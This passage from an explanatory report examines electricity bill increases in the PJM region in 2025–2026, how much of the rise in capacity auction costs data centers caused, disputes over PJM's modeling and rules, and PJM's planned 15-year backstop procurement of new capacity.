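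|---|---|---|---|
| JCP&L, New Jersey | 650 | $22.67 | 20.2% |
| Rockland Electric, New Jersey | 650 | $25.48 | 18.2% |
| PSE&G, New Jersey | 650 | $26.87 | 17.2% |
| Atlantic City Electric, New Jersey | 650 | $28.02 | 17.2% |
| AEP Ohio | 1,000 | about $27 | about 15–17% |
| Pepco, Washington, D.C. | 614 | about $10 | 9% |

Only JCP&L's increase was above 20%, and only slightly. In dollars, it was the smallest of the four New Jersey increases, but JCP&L's bills had also been the lowest. Inside Climate News' *Are You a Customer of PJM?* reported similar increases of about 20% in New Jersey and at least 10% in Illinois, and attributed them to capacity prices.

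The New Jersey regulator also called PJM's auction the main cause, and the household calculation supports this. The price in the eastern part of PJM's territory, which includes New Jersey, rose from $54.95 to $269.92. At JCP&L's average shares of 2.7 to 4.0 kW, that increase would add $18 to $26 a month. The utility's $22.67 increase falls within that range, so capacity could account for all of it.

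Ohio's percentages looked much higher because they covered only supply. According to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association (2025), default supply rates rose by 36% at AEP Ohio, by 26% to 30% at four other utilities and by 10% at AES Ohio. Scioto Post's *AEP Ohio Announces Summer Rate Hikes for Some Electric Customers* put the AEP Ohio increase at about $27 per 1,000 kWh.

AEP Ohio's total bill has to be estimated from a separate rate request. In May 2025, the company asked to raise its local delivery rates by $3.95 a month, or 2.14%, according to LeadingAge Ohio's *AEP Ohio Seeks Another Electric Distribution Base Rate Increase* (2025). If that percentage refers to the whole bill, the bill was about $185 a month. The $27 increase would then be 15% if the $185 didn't already include it, or 17% if it did.

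In Pennsylvania, default supply prices rose by between 5% and 16% at the larger utilities. They rose by 40.1% at Wellsboro Electric and 31% at Citizens' Electric, which are both small. The state commission estimates that supply makes up roughly half or more of many residential bills. On that basis, Wellsboro's total bills rose by about 20% or more, so JCP&L may not have been the only utility to pass Reuters' figure.

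The highest forecast was for western Maryland, where consultants estimated in 2024 that bills in a zone including part of Potomac Edison's territory would rise by 24%, Utility Dive reported. The state's consumer advocate later put the utility's increase at about $18 a month, or 13% of the $141 that a customer using 1,000 kWh was paying in summer 2025. Potomac Edison's customers didn't start paying the increase until October.

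Reuters was therefore right that bills in some areas would rise by more than 20%, but such increases were unusual. Where total bills are available, most increases were between 9% and 18%.

### The changes of June 2026

The capacity price rose again on 1 June 2026, from $269.92 to $329.17 per megawatt-day, but the auction price fell in the Baltimore and Dominion zones. The increase added $5.41 a month for a 3 kW household.

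New Jersey's bills hardly changed. The New Jersey Board of Public Utilities (2026) estimated that, before any credits, bills rose 1.6% at JCP&L and 0.1% at Atlantic City Electric, and fell 0.7% at Rockland Electric and 1.8% at PSE&G. The board attributed this partly to PJM's price cap. Soon after the July 2025 auction, PSE&G had predicted a nearly flat bill if energy and other supply costs stayed about the same (NJBIZ, *Auction prices spike*).

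Pennsylvania's supply prices kept rising. The table shows default prices at seven of the larger utilities, in cents per kilowatt-hour. The figures come from the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission (2025) and its *PUC Alerts Consumers to June 1 Electric Price Changes* (2026). The June 2026 prices for Duquesne Light and PECO are estimates.

| Utility | Before June 2025 | June 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 | Total change |
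|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duquesne Light | 10.85 | 12.43 | 13.75 | 14.14 | 30% |
| West Penn Power | 9.48 | 10.32 | 10.95 | 12.08 | 27% |
| Met-Ed | 11.01 | 11.91 | 12.97 | 13.95 | 27% |
| Penelec | 10.47 | 11.00 | 11.75 | 13.14 | 25% |
| PECO | 9.24 | 10.40 | 11.02 | 11.57 | 25% |
| PPL | 10.77 | 12.49 | 12.95 | 13.15 | 22% |
| Penn Power | 11.17 | 11.86 | 12.61 | 13.48 | 21% |

All seven of these utilities raised their prices by more than 20% in just over a year, though none did so in a single step. A Duquesne Light customer using 1,000 kWh a month was paying about $33 more for supply by June 2026. PECO's latest increase added about $4.94 to a typical monthly bill, according to *Electric Rates Up As Summer Approaches* (2026).

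In Ohio, default supply rates rose by just over 2% at AEP Ohio, according to *AEP Ohio SSO Rate to Cost Families More This Summer*, and by 12% at AES Ohio, according to *AES Default Rate to Raise Home Air Condition Costs 12%*. Both articles come from a site that compares suppliers' prices. AES Ohio had raised its rate by much less than AEP Ohio in 2025, so it may have passed on more of the cost a year later.

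In November 2025, average electricity prices were 25.9% higher than a year earlier in Washington, D.C., 20.3% higher in Pennsylvania and 18.6% higher in Ohio, compared with 6.8% nationally, according to federal data reported by Utility Dive. In February 2026, the annual increase was 26.3% in Virginia, 21.9% in Ohio and 19.5% in Pennsylvania, compared with 9% nationally, according to federal data reported by Facilities Dive (2026).

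The U.S. Energy Information Administration calculates these figures by dividing suppliers' revenue by the electricity they sell, according to its *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026), so they don't directly measure household rates. The state percentages also include businesses, whose prices can change more quickly. Nationally, household prices rose by 7.4% in the year to February, while the average price across all customers rose by 9%.

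Virginia's increase is surprising, since its utilities own many of their plants and can offset much of the capacity charge. Fuel costs are one possible explanation. Utilities that own gas plants still have to buy gas, and the February figure followed a winter storm that had sharply raised wholesale energy prices.

### Fuel, wires and weather

Capacity was the main cause of New Jersey's increase in June 2025, but it contributed less to later increases. According to the market monitor, the total wholesale cost of power rose by $38.34 per megawatt-hour between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Energy accounted for 61% of that increase and capacity for 34%.

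Natural gas prices were rising at the same time. The main US benchmark was $3.79 per million British thermal units in November 2025, 88.5% higher than a year earlier. Gas plants often set the price of electricity, so higher gas prices raise what suppliers pay even for power from other kinds of plant. The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission cited both gas prices and capacity costs as reasons for the June 2025 increases.

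Local delivery costs have risen over a longer period. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel reported in *High temperatures and rising utility distribution rates* (2025) that distribution rates had more than doubled since 2010 at Pepco and Delmarva Power and almost doubled at BGE. Utilities generally also use these rates to recover storm repair costs. In 2025, AEP Ohio requested $3.95 a month for its local network, about one-seventh of that June's supply increase.

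New Jersey's announcements give a rough measure of these other costs. The board expected an Atlantic City Electric customer to pay $190.62 a month from June 2025, but by February 2026 it listed the same customer's current bill as $201.54. The extra $10.92 didn't come from the 2026 supply auction, because its prices hadn't taken effect yet. For JCP&L, the difference was only 32 cents.

Transmission is a smaller part of the bill, but in Maryland its cost more than doubled in a decade. Some of the recent increase pays for keeping the Brandon Shores and Wagner power plants open until new lines can replace them. Maryland customers will pay about $180 million a year for this over roughly four years, most of it in BGE's territory. Shenstone-Harris and colleagues estimate the cost to a Washington household at about 50 cents a month.

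Hot weather can raise a household's bill more than any of these price changes. In summer 2025, a Pepco customer in Maryland paid about $237 for 1,000 kWh and $466 for 2,000 kWh. A household that doubled its use from 1,000 kWh during a heat wave would have paid $229 more that month, over ten times the estimated monthly cost of the capacity increase. Because usage affects bills this much, a high summer bill alone is poor evidence of a change in electricity prices.

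### Credits and delayed charges

Maryland Office of People's Counsel's *Customers to see higher electric bills this fall, depending on consumption* (2025) put the cost of the capacity increase for a typical BGE customer at $16 a month if spread over 12 months, or $192 in total. The regulator instead had BGE collect it over six months, which added about $30 to each of those monthly bills. This kept the increase out of the summer and winter bills but saved households very little overall. Maryland also gave customers a credit of about $40 in summer 2025 under a new state law, the Next Generation Energy Act, which equaled about a fifth of the $192.

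A more lasting credit returns the auction revenue of Brandon Shores and Wagner to the customers who pay to keep them open. For 2026–27, Maryland Office of People's Counsel's *Data center power demands drive record power auction prices* estimated the following changes in monthly bills:

| Utility in Maryland | Change from 2025–26 | After credits | Change from 2024–25, before credits |
|---|---|---|---|
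| BGE | +$0.83 | −$3.36 | +$16.49 |
| Pepco and SMECO | +$3.34 | +$2.50 | +$17.68 |
| Delmarva Power | +$5.24 | no credit | +$10.43 |
| Potomac Edison | +$3.21 | no credit | +$20.81 |

The credits turned BGE's small increase into a decrease, but its customers were still paying far more for capacity than two years earlier.

In New Jersey, Governor Mikie Sherrill declared a state of emergency over utility costs when she took office in January 2026. Her order required the state regulator to start issuing credits by 1 July to offset that June's supply increases. A credit of $2.23 a month would have canceled the largest of those increases, at JCP&L. Canceling the 2025 increase as well would have taken another $22.67 a month.

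PJM's price cap has probably saved households more than these credits have, although the saving doesn't appear on their bills. PJM simulated the auctions without the cap, keeping sellers' offers the same. At the simulated prices, a 3 kW household would have paid about $5 more a month in 2026–27, $18 more in 2027–28 and $21 more in 2028–29. Customers whose utilities own power plants would have saved less.

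### What forecasters expect

After the July 2025 auction, PJM (2025) predicted that the new price would raise some customers' bills by 1.5% to 5% in 2026–27, depending on how states and suppliers passed on the cost. It said bills might fall in the two zones where the auction price had dropped. In the household example, the extra $5.41 a month is a similar increase, equal to 3% of PSE&G's average bill after June 2025 and 4% of JCP&L's.

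PJM forecast only the effect of capacity prices on bills, so the change in the whole bill doesn't show whether the forecast was right. In New Jersey, JCP&L's 1.6% increase was near the bottom of PJM's range, and the changes at the other three utilities were below that range, partly because other supply costs offset the higher capacity price. Pennsylvania's supply prices often rose by more than 5%, but supply is only part of the bill, and its price includes fuel as well as capacity.

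Households can already estimate their capacity costs for the next two years. If all other costs stayed the same, the higher auction price for 2027–28 would add about 40 cents a month to a 3 kW household's bill, and the lower price for 2028–29 would then reduce it by about 77 cents a month. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel's *Data center power demands again drive record power auction prices* likewise found that the December 2025 auction's financial results were similar to the previous auction's. For 2029–30, even a price at the cap would add only $1.17 a month.

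According to Kearney and McLaughlin (2025), in *Power costs soar in PJM region as data center demand spikes*, the consulting firm ICF made a much more alarming estimate that residential rates in PJM's territory could rise by 30% to 60% by 2030, largely because of the capacity auctions. ICF assumed that demand, mainly from data centers, would grow faster than companies could build new power plants. Kearney and McLaughlin noted that households would also have to pay for utilities' spending on power lines and other equipment. AEP and Dominion had greatly increased their spending plans that year to serve data centers.

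ICF's assumption about supply has held up so far, but its forecast is hard to reconcile with the cap. For a JCP&L customer paying about $135 a month after June 2025, a 30% increase would add about $40 a month. For capacity alone to add that much to a 3 kW household's bill, the capacity price would have to reach about $710 per megawatt-day, more than twice the cap. When ICF made its forecast in August 2025, the cap was due to expire in May 2028. It now lasts until the end of May 2030, so most of an increase that large would have to come from fuel, power lines or other costs.

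## How much of the increase data centers caused

PJM's market monitor attributes $29.4 billion of the cost of the last four capacity auctions to data centers. That is 46% of the $63.6 billion total, Joseph Bowring, president of Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive in July 2026. The estimate is the best available measure of data centers' effect on capacity costs. It doesn't mean that all other causes together account for only the other 54%, or that data centers account for 46% of the rise in customers' bills.

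### Rerunning the auctions without data centers

The monitor removes data centers from PJM's demand forecast and runs the auction again, leaving everything else unchanged. With less demand, the price falls. The difference between the actual cost and the cost in the rerun is the effect of the data centers.

Monitoring Analytics' *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) puts the effect of data centers at $23.10 billion over the first three auctions, including $7.27 billion for 2026–27 and $6.50 billion for 2027–28. That leaves $9.33 billion for 2025–26. Bowring's figure for the July 2026 auction was $6.3 billion.

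| Delivery year | Actual cost, $ billion | Cost without data centers, $ billion | Effect of data centers, $ billion | Share of actual cost | Increase over cost without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–26 | 14.7 | 5.4 | 9.3 | 64% | 174% |
| 2026–27 | 16.1 | 8.9 | 7.3 | 45% | 82% |
| 2027–28 | 16.4 | 9.9 | 6.5 | 40% | 66% |
| 2028–29 | 16.4 | 10.1 | 6.3 | 38% | 62% |
| Total | 63.6 | 34.2 | 29.4 | 46% | 86% |

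The last two columns show why press reports of the same result can look different. Carrier Management (2026) reported that data centers had raised costs by more than 60% in the July 2026 auction, while Utility Dive described the same $6.3 billion as a 38% share of costs.

Press totals for the first two auctions conflict. Utility Dive reported $16.6 billion in October 2025, while Bloomberg's *Largest US Grid Costs Rose $7.3 Billion Due to Data Centers* (2025) reported $16.1 billion. The monitor's later figures support $16.6 billion. Bloomberg's number matches the cost of the whole July 2025 auction, so it may have been a mix-up.

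### Existing and forecast data centers

The monitor also reruns the auctions with only the forecast growth removed, which includes new data centers and expansion at existing ones. The megawatt figures below come from a January 2026 presentation by Monitoring Analytics.

| Delivery year | Existing data centers, MW | Forecast growth, MW | Effect of forecast growth alone, $ billion | Effect of all data centers, $ billion |
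|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–26 | 3,273 | 4,654 | 7.7 | 9.3 |
| 2026–27 | 4,101 | 7,892 | about 7.3 | 7.3 |
| 2027–28 | 4,053 | 13,018 | 6.2 | 6.5 |

RTO Insider reported $7.7 billion for 2025–26. Utility Dive reported $6.2 billion for 2027–28 and $21.3 billion for the three auctions together, which leaves $7.4 billion for 2026–27.

Forecast growth therefore accounts for more than 90% of the effect in those three auctions. Roughly 11,000 MW of data centers had been connected by October 2026, close to the forecast for that year, so this doesn't mean customers paid for data centers that never appeared. The 13,018 MW of growth expected by 2027 is less certain, because PJM lowered its near-term forecasts a month after the auction that used that figure.

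The rerun without forecast data center growth is also the better guide to why costs rose, because existing data centers were already using power when capacity was cheap. Capacity cost $2.2 billion for 2024–25 and $14.7 billion for 2025–26, an increase of $12.5 billion. Removing the forecast growth would have avoided $7.7 billion of that increase, or about 62%. The comparison is rough because Dominion joined the auction for 2025–26, adding both demand and power plants.

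Even with every data center removed, the 2025–26 auction would have cost $5.4 billion, more than twice as much as the year before, so other factors also raised the price. In June 2025, the market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, called the market's condition "almost entirely the result of large load additions from data centers", as the American Public Power Association reported. By August 2026, it was telling PJM's members that data centers had not caused all of the increase in capacity costs, which fits its own auction reruns better than the earlier statement does.

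### What customers have actually paid

The $29.4 billion is extra auction revenue, and much of it isn't due yet. By early December 2026, PJM had charged suppliers for all of 2025–26 and half of 2026–27. Data centers added about $13 billion to the charges for those 18 months.

Monitoring Analytics' *Proposed reliability backstop auction design V6* (2026) described the $23 billion from the first three auctions as costs that data centers imposed on existing customers. That figure overstates what other customers pay. Data centers buy capacity too, and 11,000 MW is about 7% of PJM's forecast peak for 2026. Utilities that own power plants also earn some of the extra revenue, which can offset their customers' costs.

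A household responsible for 3 kW of peak demand, whose supplier pays the main auction price, had a capacity cost of $296 in 2025–26. At the monitor's 64% share, data centers account for about $16 a month of that. In 2026–27, the capacity cost is $360, and the 45% share comes to about $14 a month. Both amounts are substantial but smaller than the bill increases of $23 to $28 that New Jersey households saw in June 2025.

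The monitor estimated that data centers added $10.48 per megawatt-hour to wholesale costs in the first seven months of 2026. That was 9% of the total wholesale cost of $116.53 per megawatt-hour, and more than half of the cost of capacity. The estimate excludes any increase data centers caused in energy and transmission prices (Utility Dive, 2026).

Data centers must have raised energy prices somewhat, because PJM has to run more expensive plants to serve them. But other causes explain much of the recent increase. When a line is overloaded and no available plant can relieve it, PJM applies a penalty price, usually $2,000 per megawatt-hour. These penalties accounted for 45% of the rise in real-time energy prices between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, and fuel for another 35%. Most of these overloads on the highest-capacity lines affected happened during Winter Storm Fern.

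The monitor largely blames PJM for the penalties. PJM often enters line limits about 5% below the real ones, which triggers the penalty sooner. The monitor considers about 94% of the resulting penalties wrong. Heavy data center load can still help push a line to its limit. On 26 May 2026, lines in Northern Virginia's Data Center Alley exceeded their limits for several hours.

Some of data centers' effect on transmission costs is easier to trace. Behr reported that the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, found more than 150 local projects in seven PJM states between 2022 and 2024 that utilities needed only to connect data centers. Projects approved in 2024 will cost customers more than $4 billion. Customers pay for lines over decades, so the amount in any one year's bills is much smaller.

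### How the price cap hides part of the effect

Between the auctions for 2025–26 and 2027–28, data center demand in PJM's forecast more than doubled, from 7,927 MW to 17,071 MW. Yet the monitor's estimate of its effect fell from $9.3 billion to $6.5 billion because the price had reached the cap. Beyond that point, more demand worsens the shortage but doesn't raise the price.

Subtracting the cost without data centers from what the auction would have cost without the cap gives a rough estimate of the hidden effect. In simulations without the cap, the auctions cost roughly $19 billion, $26 billion and $30 billion for the three years from 2026–27, so data centers would have added about $10 billion, $16 billion and $20 billion. Customers didn't pay these amounts, and the simulations assume unchanged offers, but these estimates rise each year, while the official ones fall.

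The price floor may also have hidden some of the effect. The monitor's rerun for 2026–27 works out to an average price of about $181 per megawatt-day, just above the floor of $177.24 (Langbein 2025, *2026/2027 BRA Auction Results*). If the floor kept the rerun price from falling further, that would explain why removing existing data centers in addition to the forecast growth made almost no further difference that year.

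The cap has also made some forecasts out of date. In October 2025, the Natural Resources Defense Council predicted that the data center growth then forecast would cost an average family about $70 a month by 2028. It expected capacity to cost $27 billion to $30 billion a year once the cap expired. PJM's simulation of 2028–29 without the cap fell within that range, so the group had judged the shortage well. But regulators extended the cap, and the actual cost was $16.4 billion.

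### Why the causes can add up to more than 100%

Suppose a grid needs 95 MW of capacity and power plants offer 105 MW at $50 per megawatt-day. Any additional capacity costs $300. Then data centers add 8 MW of demand, and plants supplying 8 MW of the $50 capacity close. The grid now needs 103 MW but can get only 97 MW at $50, so the price of all 103 MW rises to $300.

If one analyst removes the data centers, the grid needs 95 MW and has 97 MW. The price returns to $50, so the analyst concludes that the data centers caused the whole increase. If another analyst instead puts the closed plants back, the grid needs 103 MW and has 105 MW, which also returns the price to $50. That analyst concludes that the closures caused the whole increase. Both are right, even though their shares add up to 200%.

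With a larger shortage, the same method can give the opposite answer. If data centers add 12 MW and closures remove 12 MW, the grid needs 107 MW and has 93 MW. Reversing only one of these changes still leaves the grid 2 MW short, so the price stays at $300. By this method, neither change appears to have caused any of the price increase, even though together they caused all of it.

The estimates for 2025–26 overlap in the same way. The monitor attributed $9.3 billion to data centers. Synapse's price estimate implies that including the two omitted Maryland plants would have saved about $5.3 billion, if the price had fallen that much everywhere. The Natural Resources Defense Council's estimate implies that 7 GW of new plants would have saved up to $8.5 billion. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, blame PJM's treatment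 of gas plants for $6.7 billion. These estimates add up to nearly $30 billion, but the auction cost only $14.7 billion.

The monitor's 46% is an estimate of how much less the auctions would have cost without data centers. That doesn't mean everyone else caused the other 54%, because removing the same amount of air conditioning demand from the same places would have saved about as much. The reason to single out data centers is that they are new. PJM attributed to them nearly all of the growth in forecast peak demand before the December 2025 auction.

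The reruns also become less realistic the further they extend. Without data centers, low capacity prices would probably have led more owners to close their plants, and the price would eventually have risen anyway. The monitor accepts that ordinary demand growth would have tightened the market, but more slowly.

### The rival explanations

After the July 2024 auction, the monitor published sets of reruns that changed different rules and assumptions. The second set, Monitoring Analytics' *Analysis of the 2025/2026 RPM Base Residual Auction Part B* (2024), tested the effect of leaving out plants that PJM was paying to stay open, together with several other factors. Data centers became the focus in the seventh set, in June 2025.

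**Accreditation.** PJM's new way of rating plants, which gives gas plants less credit, is the most disputed of these changes. According to Boswall and colleagues, the monitor estimated in September 2024 that PJM's failure to credit gas plants with their higher output in cold weather cost $2.7 billion if the required reserve margin stayed the same, and up to $8.0 billion if it didn't.

PJM (2024) replied that the auction would have cleared at its maximum price, about $452 that year, throughout the territory under an alternative to the framework FERC had approved. If PJM is right, the new framework made capacity cheaper than that alternative would have. PJM also accused the monitor of ignoring some of its own recent recommendations. Both sides could claim support from a rerun because each compared the auction with a different hypothetical one.

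The demand curve changed at the same time. PJM (2024) had lowered its estimate of the net cost of a new plant from $293 to $229 per megawatt-day. That alone would have reduced the maximum price to about $343. But the rules set the maximum at the plant's full cost if that was higher, so the actual maximum was about $110 above that. The auction cleared below both maximums, though a higher maximum also raises the sloping part of the curve beneath it.

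There is a strong case that leaving out the two Maryland plants raised the 2025–26 price. Customers were already going to pay to keep those plants open, and the plants could run in an emergency, yet PJM bought capacity as if they didn't exist. For 2026–27, PJM entered 1,637 MW from plants under contracts to stay open. It also began requiring existing wind, solar and hydroelectric plants to offer capacity.

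The price still rose to the cap when the plants were included, so their omission is a poor explanation for prices in the later auctions. This doesn't prove that the omission had no effect in 2024, because the forecast for the next auction also included about 4,100 MW more data center load, which more than offset the capacity the plants added.

**Market power.** The monitor judged the results of the first three high-priced auctions uncompetitive. Sellers can have an incentive to withhold capacity even if they break no rules. On Synapse's figures, each missing 100 MW raised the 2025–26 price by about $5 per MW-day. An owner with 6,000 MW who withheld 100 MW would have lost about $27,000 a day on that capacity and gained $29,500 on the rest. Smaller owners would have lost money, and PJM restricts withholding by limiting offers and requiring owners to offer most plants. This example shows that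 some owners could have had an incentive to withhold capacity, but it isn't evidence that any did.

These disputes about rules mattered to the state consumer advocates who asked FERC for a new auction after the 2024 price jump, because FERC can correct an unjust rule but can't reverse data center growth. The $269.92 price still took effect in June 2025.

Supply didn't rise to meet demand because old plants closed and new projects were held up in the connection backlog. The maximum output of the resources eligible for the auction fell by about 6,500 MW before 2025–26, more than the 4,654 MW of forecast data center growth. If those plants had stayed open, or if developers had finished more of the 46 GW of approved projects, the same data centers would have raised the price much less.

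Data centers are also partly responsible for the weak supply, because uncertainty about how many will open discourages investment in new power plants, as Lahvis and colleagues point out.

On balance, data centers were the largest new pressure on the market, and that pressure raised costs so much because construction was slow. PJM's rules probably added billions of dollars to the cost of the 2025–26 auction. They explain less of what happened afterwards, since PJM corrected some of them and the shortage still grew.

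### SemiAnalysis and the $12 billion error

In an August 2026 article, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI infrastructure, went further than others in shifting the blame from data centers to PJM. Boswall and colleagues argue that modeling mistakes led PJM to underestimate the capacity of its existing plants by about 4 GW, and that customers overpaid by about $12 billion in two auctions as a result.

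They rebuilt the model that PJM uses to set its reliability requirement, working from PJM's manual and published data. Where PJM doesn't publish the data, they used substitutes, mostly from the federal energy statistics agency. They then changed two assumptions.

The first change was to credit gas and other fuel-burning plants with the extra power they can produce in winter. Cold air is denser, so more of it passes through a turbine. The winter gain averages 8.4% for combustion turbines, according to PJM. The second change was to assume that plants had become less likely to fail together in the cold, because many owners had protected their equipment after Winter Storm Elliott. Boswall and colleagues assumed that this protection was 50% effective for 2025–26 and raised the figure by ten percentage points each year after that.

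Finally, they reconstructed the supply and demand curves for each auction and worked out a new price.

| Delivery year | Reduction in requirement, MW | Actual price, $ per MW-day | Recalculated price, $ per MW-day | Saving, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–26 | 2,879 | 270 | 135 | 6.7 |
| 2026–27 | 3,396 | 329 | 230 | 4.9 |
| 2027–28 | 4,513 | 333 | 333 | 0 |
| 2028–29 | 3,824 | 325 | 325 | 0 |

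The saving for the first two years is $11.57 billion, with a range of $8.0 billion to $14.5 billion. In 2025–26, PJM would have bought only 14 MW less capacity but paid half as much for all of it. The saving in the last two auctions is zero because the shortage was so large that even a lower requirement would have left the price at the cap. This doesn't mean the model had become accurate. As with the larger shortage in the example, correcting one cause isn't enough to bring the price down.

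The argument about cold air has good support. E3, a consulting firm that PJM hired to review its method, found that PJM lowers plants' ratings in hot weather but doesn't raise them in cold weather. PJM tested the correction in May 2025 and found that it reduced the expected hours of winter shortage by 33% and the required reserve margin by 1.1 percentage points. That reduction in the margin is roughly 1.7 GW of installed capacity, similar to the 1.3 to 2.2 GW that Boswall and colleagues found for cold air alone.

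PJM didn't adopt the change. According to Boswall and colleagues, one of its main reasons was that it would first have to study whether the lines could deliver the extra power. A task force supported a proposal to fix the ratings, but the proposal failed in a senior committee of PJM's members. In its 2024 exchange with the monitor, PJM argued more generally that FERC had approved the framework and that at least one alternative would have produced an even higher price.

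The evidence on winter protection is weaker. More than 400 generators had reported improvements by January 2024, and far fewer plants failed in later storms than during Elliott. But generator owners reported those improvements themselves, and the 50% starting figure is an assumption. Boswall and colleagues put outages during Winter Storm Fern at 18 to 19 GW, or about 10% of the fleet, while PJM put them at 24.3 GW, or about 13%. PJM also had to set the requirement for 2025–26 before most of the storms that now make the fleet look safer.

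The savings also depend on sellers making the same offers at half the price, but some plants might have left the market instead. The monitor's estimate for cold air alone ranges from $2.7 billion to $8.0 billion, depending on one assumption about the reserve margin.

SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells an energy model that tracks power plants and data centers' orders for on-site power equipment, and its customers may prefer an explanation in which PJM is at fault. It also argues that states should attract more data centers. Only subscribers can see the detailed method for its PJM study. None of this makes the calculation wrong, and PJM's own test supports part of it. But the $12 billion figure is better read as an estimate based on one plausible set of assumptions than as a measured loss.

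The monitor could be right about data centers even if Boswall and colleagues are also right. On their account, better modeling would have left PJM with a few gigawatts to spare in 2024, and the same growth in demand would have raised prices less.

### When large customers lower other people's rates

Much of what a utility spends doesn't depend on how much electricity it sells. For example, a utility that spends $600 million a year on its network and sells 12 million megawatt-hours has an average network cost of $50 per megawatt-hour. A data center drawing a steady 340 MW would buy about 3 million more megawatt-hours a year. If connecting it costs the utility $30 million a year, the average falls to $42 and everyone gains. If connecting it costs $225 million a year, the average rises to $55. The other customers gain only if the data center adds less than $150 million a year to the utility's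 costs.

National evidence suggests that growth in electricity demand has often not been the main cause of rate increases. E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) found that the largest increases came with a fall in demand. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research center, found similar results everywhere except in the PJM region.

Studies like these can't easily show whether data center growth lowers rates or low rates attract the growth, because data center companies look for places with plenty of cheap power. Researchers at Georgia Tech found that retail rates rose slightly on average after data centers first arrived in a sample of US counties. E3 cautions that this result also needs more work before anyone applies it to today's much larger clusters.

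PJM's capacity market explains why it is an exception. Cost sharing works best when a grid has spare plants and lines, and when the new customer stays long enough to pay for anything built for it. PJM has had hardly any spare capacity since July 2024, so a new customer there pays for its own share of capacity but can also raise the price for everyone else.

By the monitor's estimate, the 4,654 MW of data center growth forecast in the 2025–26 auction raised the total cost of capacity by $7.7 billion. Those data centers would have paid roughly $0.5 billion for capacity if they had all opened on time. They would also have made up about 3% of peak demand. If they had paid 3% of PJM's $15 billion transmission bill without needing any new lines, they would have saved other customers about $0.45 billion. Savings on local wires could add to that, but they would have to reach nearly $7 billion to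 offset the rest of the increase.

While the capacity price is at the cap, adding another data center does not raise it, so the data center's contribution to fixed costs might even lower some bills in the short run. But the added demand increases the risk of shortages, and it will raise the capacity price if the cap expires before supply recovers.

Boswall and colleagues blame PJM's market design, and this argument is stronger than their $12 billion estimate. PJM pays old and new plants the same price under one-year commitments, so a shortage raises the cost of nearly the whole fleet. In the neighboring Midwestern market, utilities met about 86% of their summer 2025 requirement outside the auction, so a jump in the auction price affected only the rest. Britain gives new plants contracts of up to 15 years and generally pays existing ones year by year.

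Within PJM, the customers most likely to benefit from new data centers are those whose utility owns enough power plants to meet the added demand, has room on its lines and can make the data centers pay the costs they add. Households in New Jersey or Maryland whose suppliers buy capacity at auction don't have that protection.

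## The emergency purchase of extra capacity

PJM did not secure enough capacity in its last two capacity auctions, and high prices have brought few new plants. PJM therefore plans a one-time purchase, called the backstop procurement, outside the regular auction. PJM would offer new plants contracts of up to 15 years and charge the extra cost to the areas where demand from data centers is growing. It meant to announce the winners by 2 December 2026, but FERC suspended the plan in September. PJM now hopes to open bidding on 1 March 2027.

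### What PJM would buy

The starting target was 6,831 MW of accredited capacity, the amount by which the July 2026 auction fell short of its requirement. Under the August rules in PJM's *DRAFT Manual 18 Attachment F* (2026), only resources that add capacity to the grid can bid. They include new power plants and batteries, upgrades that raise an existing plant's output, and closed plants that reopen. Customers can also offer to cut their consumption, generally at sites that haven't sold this service to PJM before. Everything must be ready by 1 June 2032.

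PJM's *Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026), a proposal published in May, excludes plants whose owners have only postponed closing them and plants that stay open under a federal emergency order. It also excludes capacity PJM has already bought, because buying it again wouldn't reduce the shortage.

Power plant bidders have to show a construction schedule, a financing plan, a permitting plan and experience with a similar project. PJM accepts a timetable for ordering turbines, but a bidder that says it has already secured them must show a signed order or reservation, not just a letter of intent.

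Bidders must also post collateral equal to 20% of three years' contract payments, to cover penalties if the plant opens late or never opens. For 100 MW at $400 per megawatt-day, that is about $8.8 million. This should discourage frivolous bids, but a gas plant of that accredited size might cost $380 million to build, so a developer could still abandon the project if costs rose sharply.

PJM would rank the qualifying offers by the first year in which they can provide capacity, then by their average cost over the contract. Suppose it needs 1,000 MW and has three offers:

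- 600 MW from 2029 at $600 per megawatt-day
- 400 MW from 2030 at $480
- 400 MW from 2031 at $420

PJM would take the first two, even though the third is the cheapest. Their average price is $552, just under PJM's limit of $555. If the 2030 plant's price were $500, the average would be $560 and PJM would have to consider another combination, such as the 2029 and 2031 plants, which average $528. The limit applies only to the average, so PJM can pay more than $555 for an individual plant.

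Each winner gets the price it asked for, instead of the single clearing price of the regular auction.

| | Regular auction | Backstop procurement |
|---|---|---|
| Who can sell | Existing and new resources | New resources only |
| Length of commitment | One year | Up to 15 years, ending in May 2043 |
| Price per MW-day | One clearing price, now capped at about $325–338 | Each winner's own offer, averaging no more than $555 |
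| Local shortages | Can set higher prices in constrained areas | Ignores location |
| Who pays | Retail suppliers, by share of peak demand | Retail suppliers in areas with growing large loads |

Paying each seller the price it bids doesn't guarantee low bids. PJM expects sellers to guess the highest price it will accept and bid close to that rather than their actual cost. In May, PJM declined to set a numerical price limit in advance because a published figure might skew both the bids and private negotiations, but it had published one by the end of July.

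Ignoring location carries a different risk. PJM says it can't estimate 15 years ahead how much power the lines into each area will carry, so it might buy a plant in Illinois to fill a shortage that data centers in Virginia helped cause. If the lines between the two states were full, the data centers would face a higher risk of blackouts despite the purchase.

### How a 15-year contract pays a plant

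An investor in a power plant normally knows the capacity price for only one year at a time. Under the backstop, a winning plant would still sell its capacity in the regular auctions, where it would have to offer at $0 so that PJM is almost certain to accept the offer. PJM would then adjust the payment to match the contract price.

PJM gives the example of a 100 MW plant with a contract price of $400 per megawatt per day. If the regular price is $300, the plant earns $30,000 a day from the auction and another $10,000 under the contract. If the regular price is $500, it earns $50,000 and gives back $10,000. Either way, it ends up with $40,000 a day, or $14.6 million a year. Without the contract, it would earn only about $6.4 million in a year when the price fell to $175.

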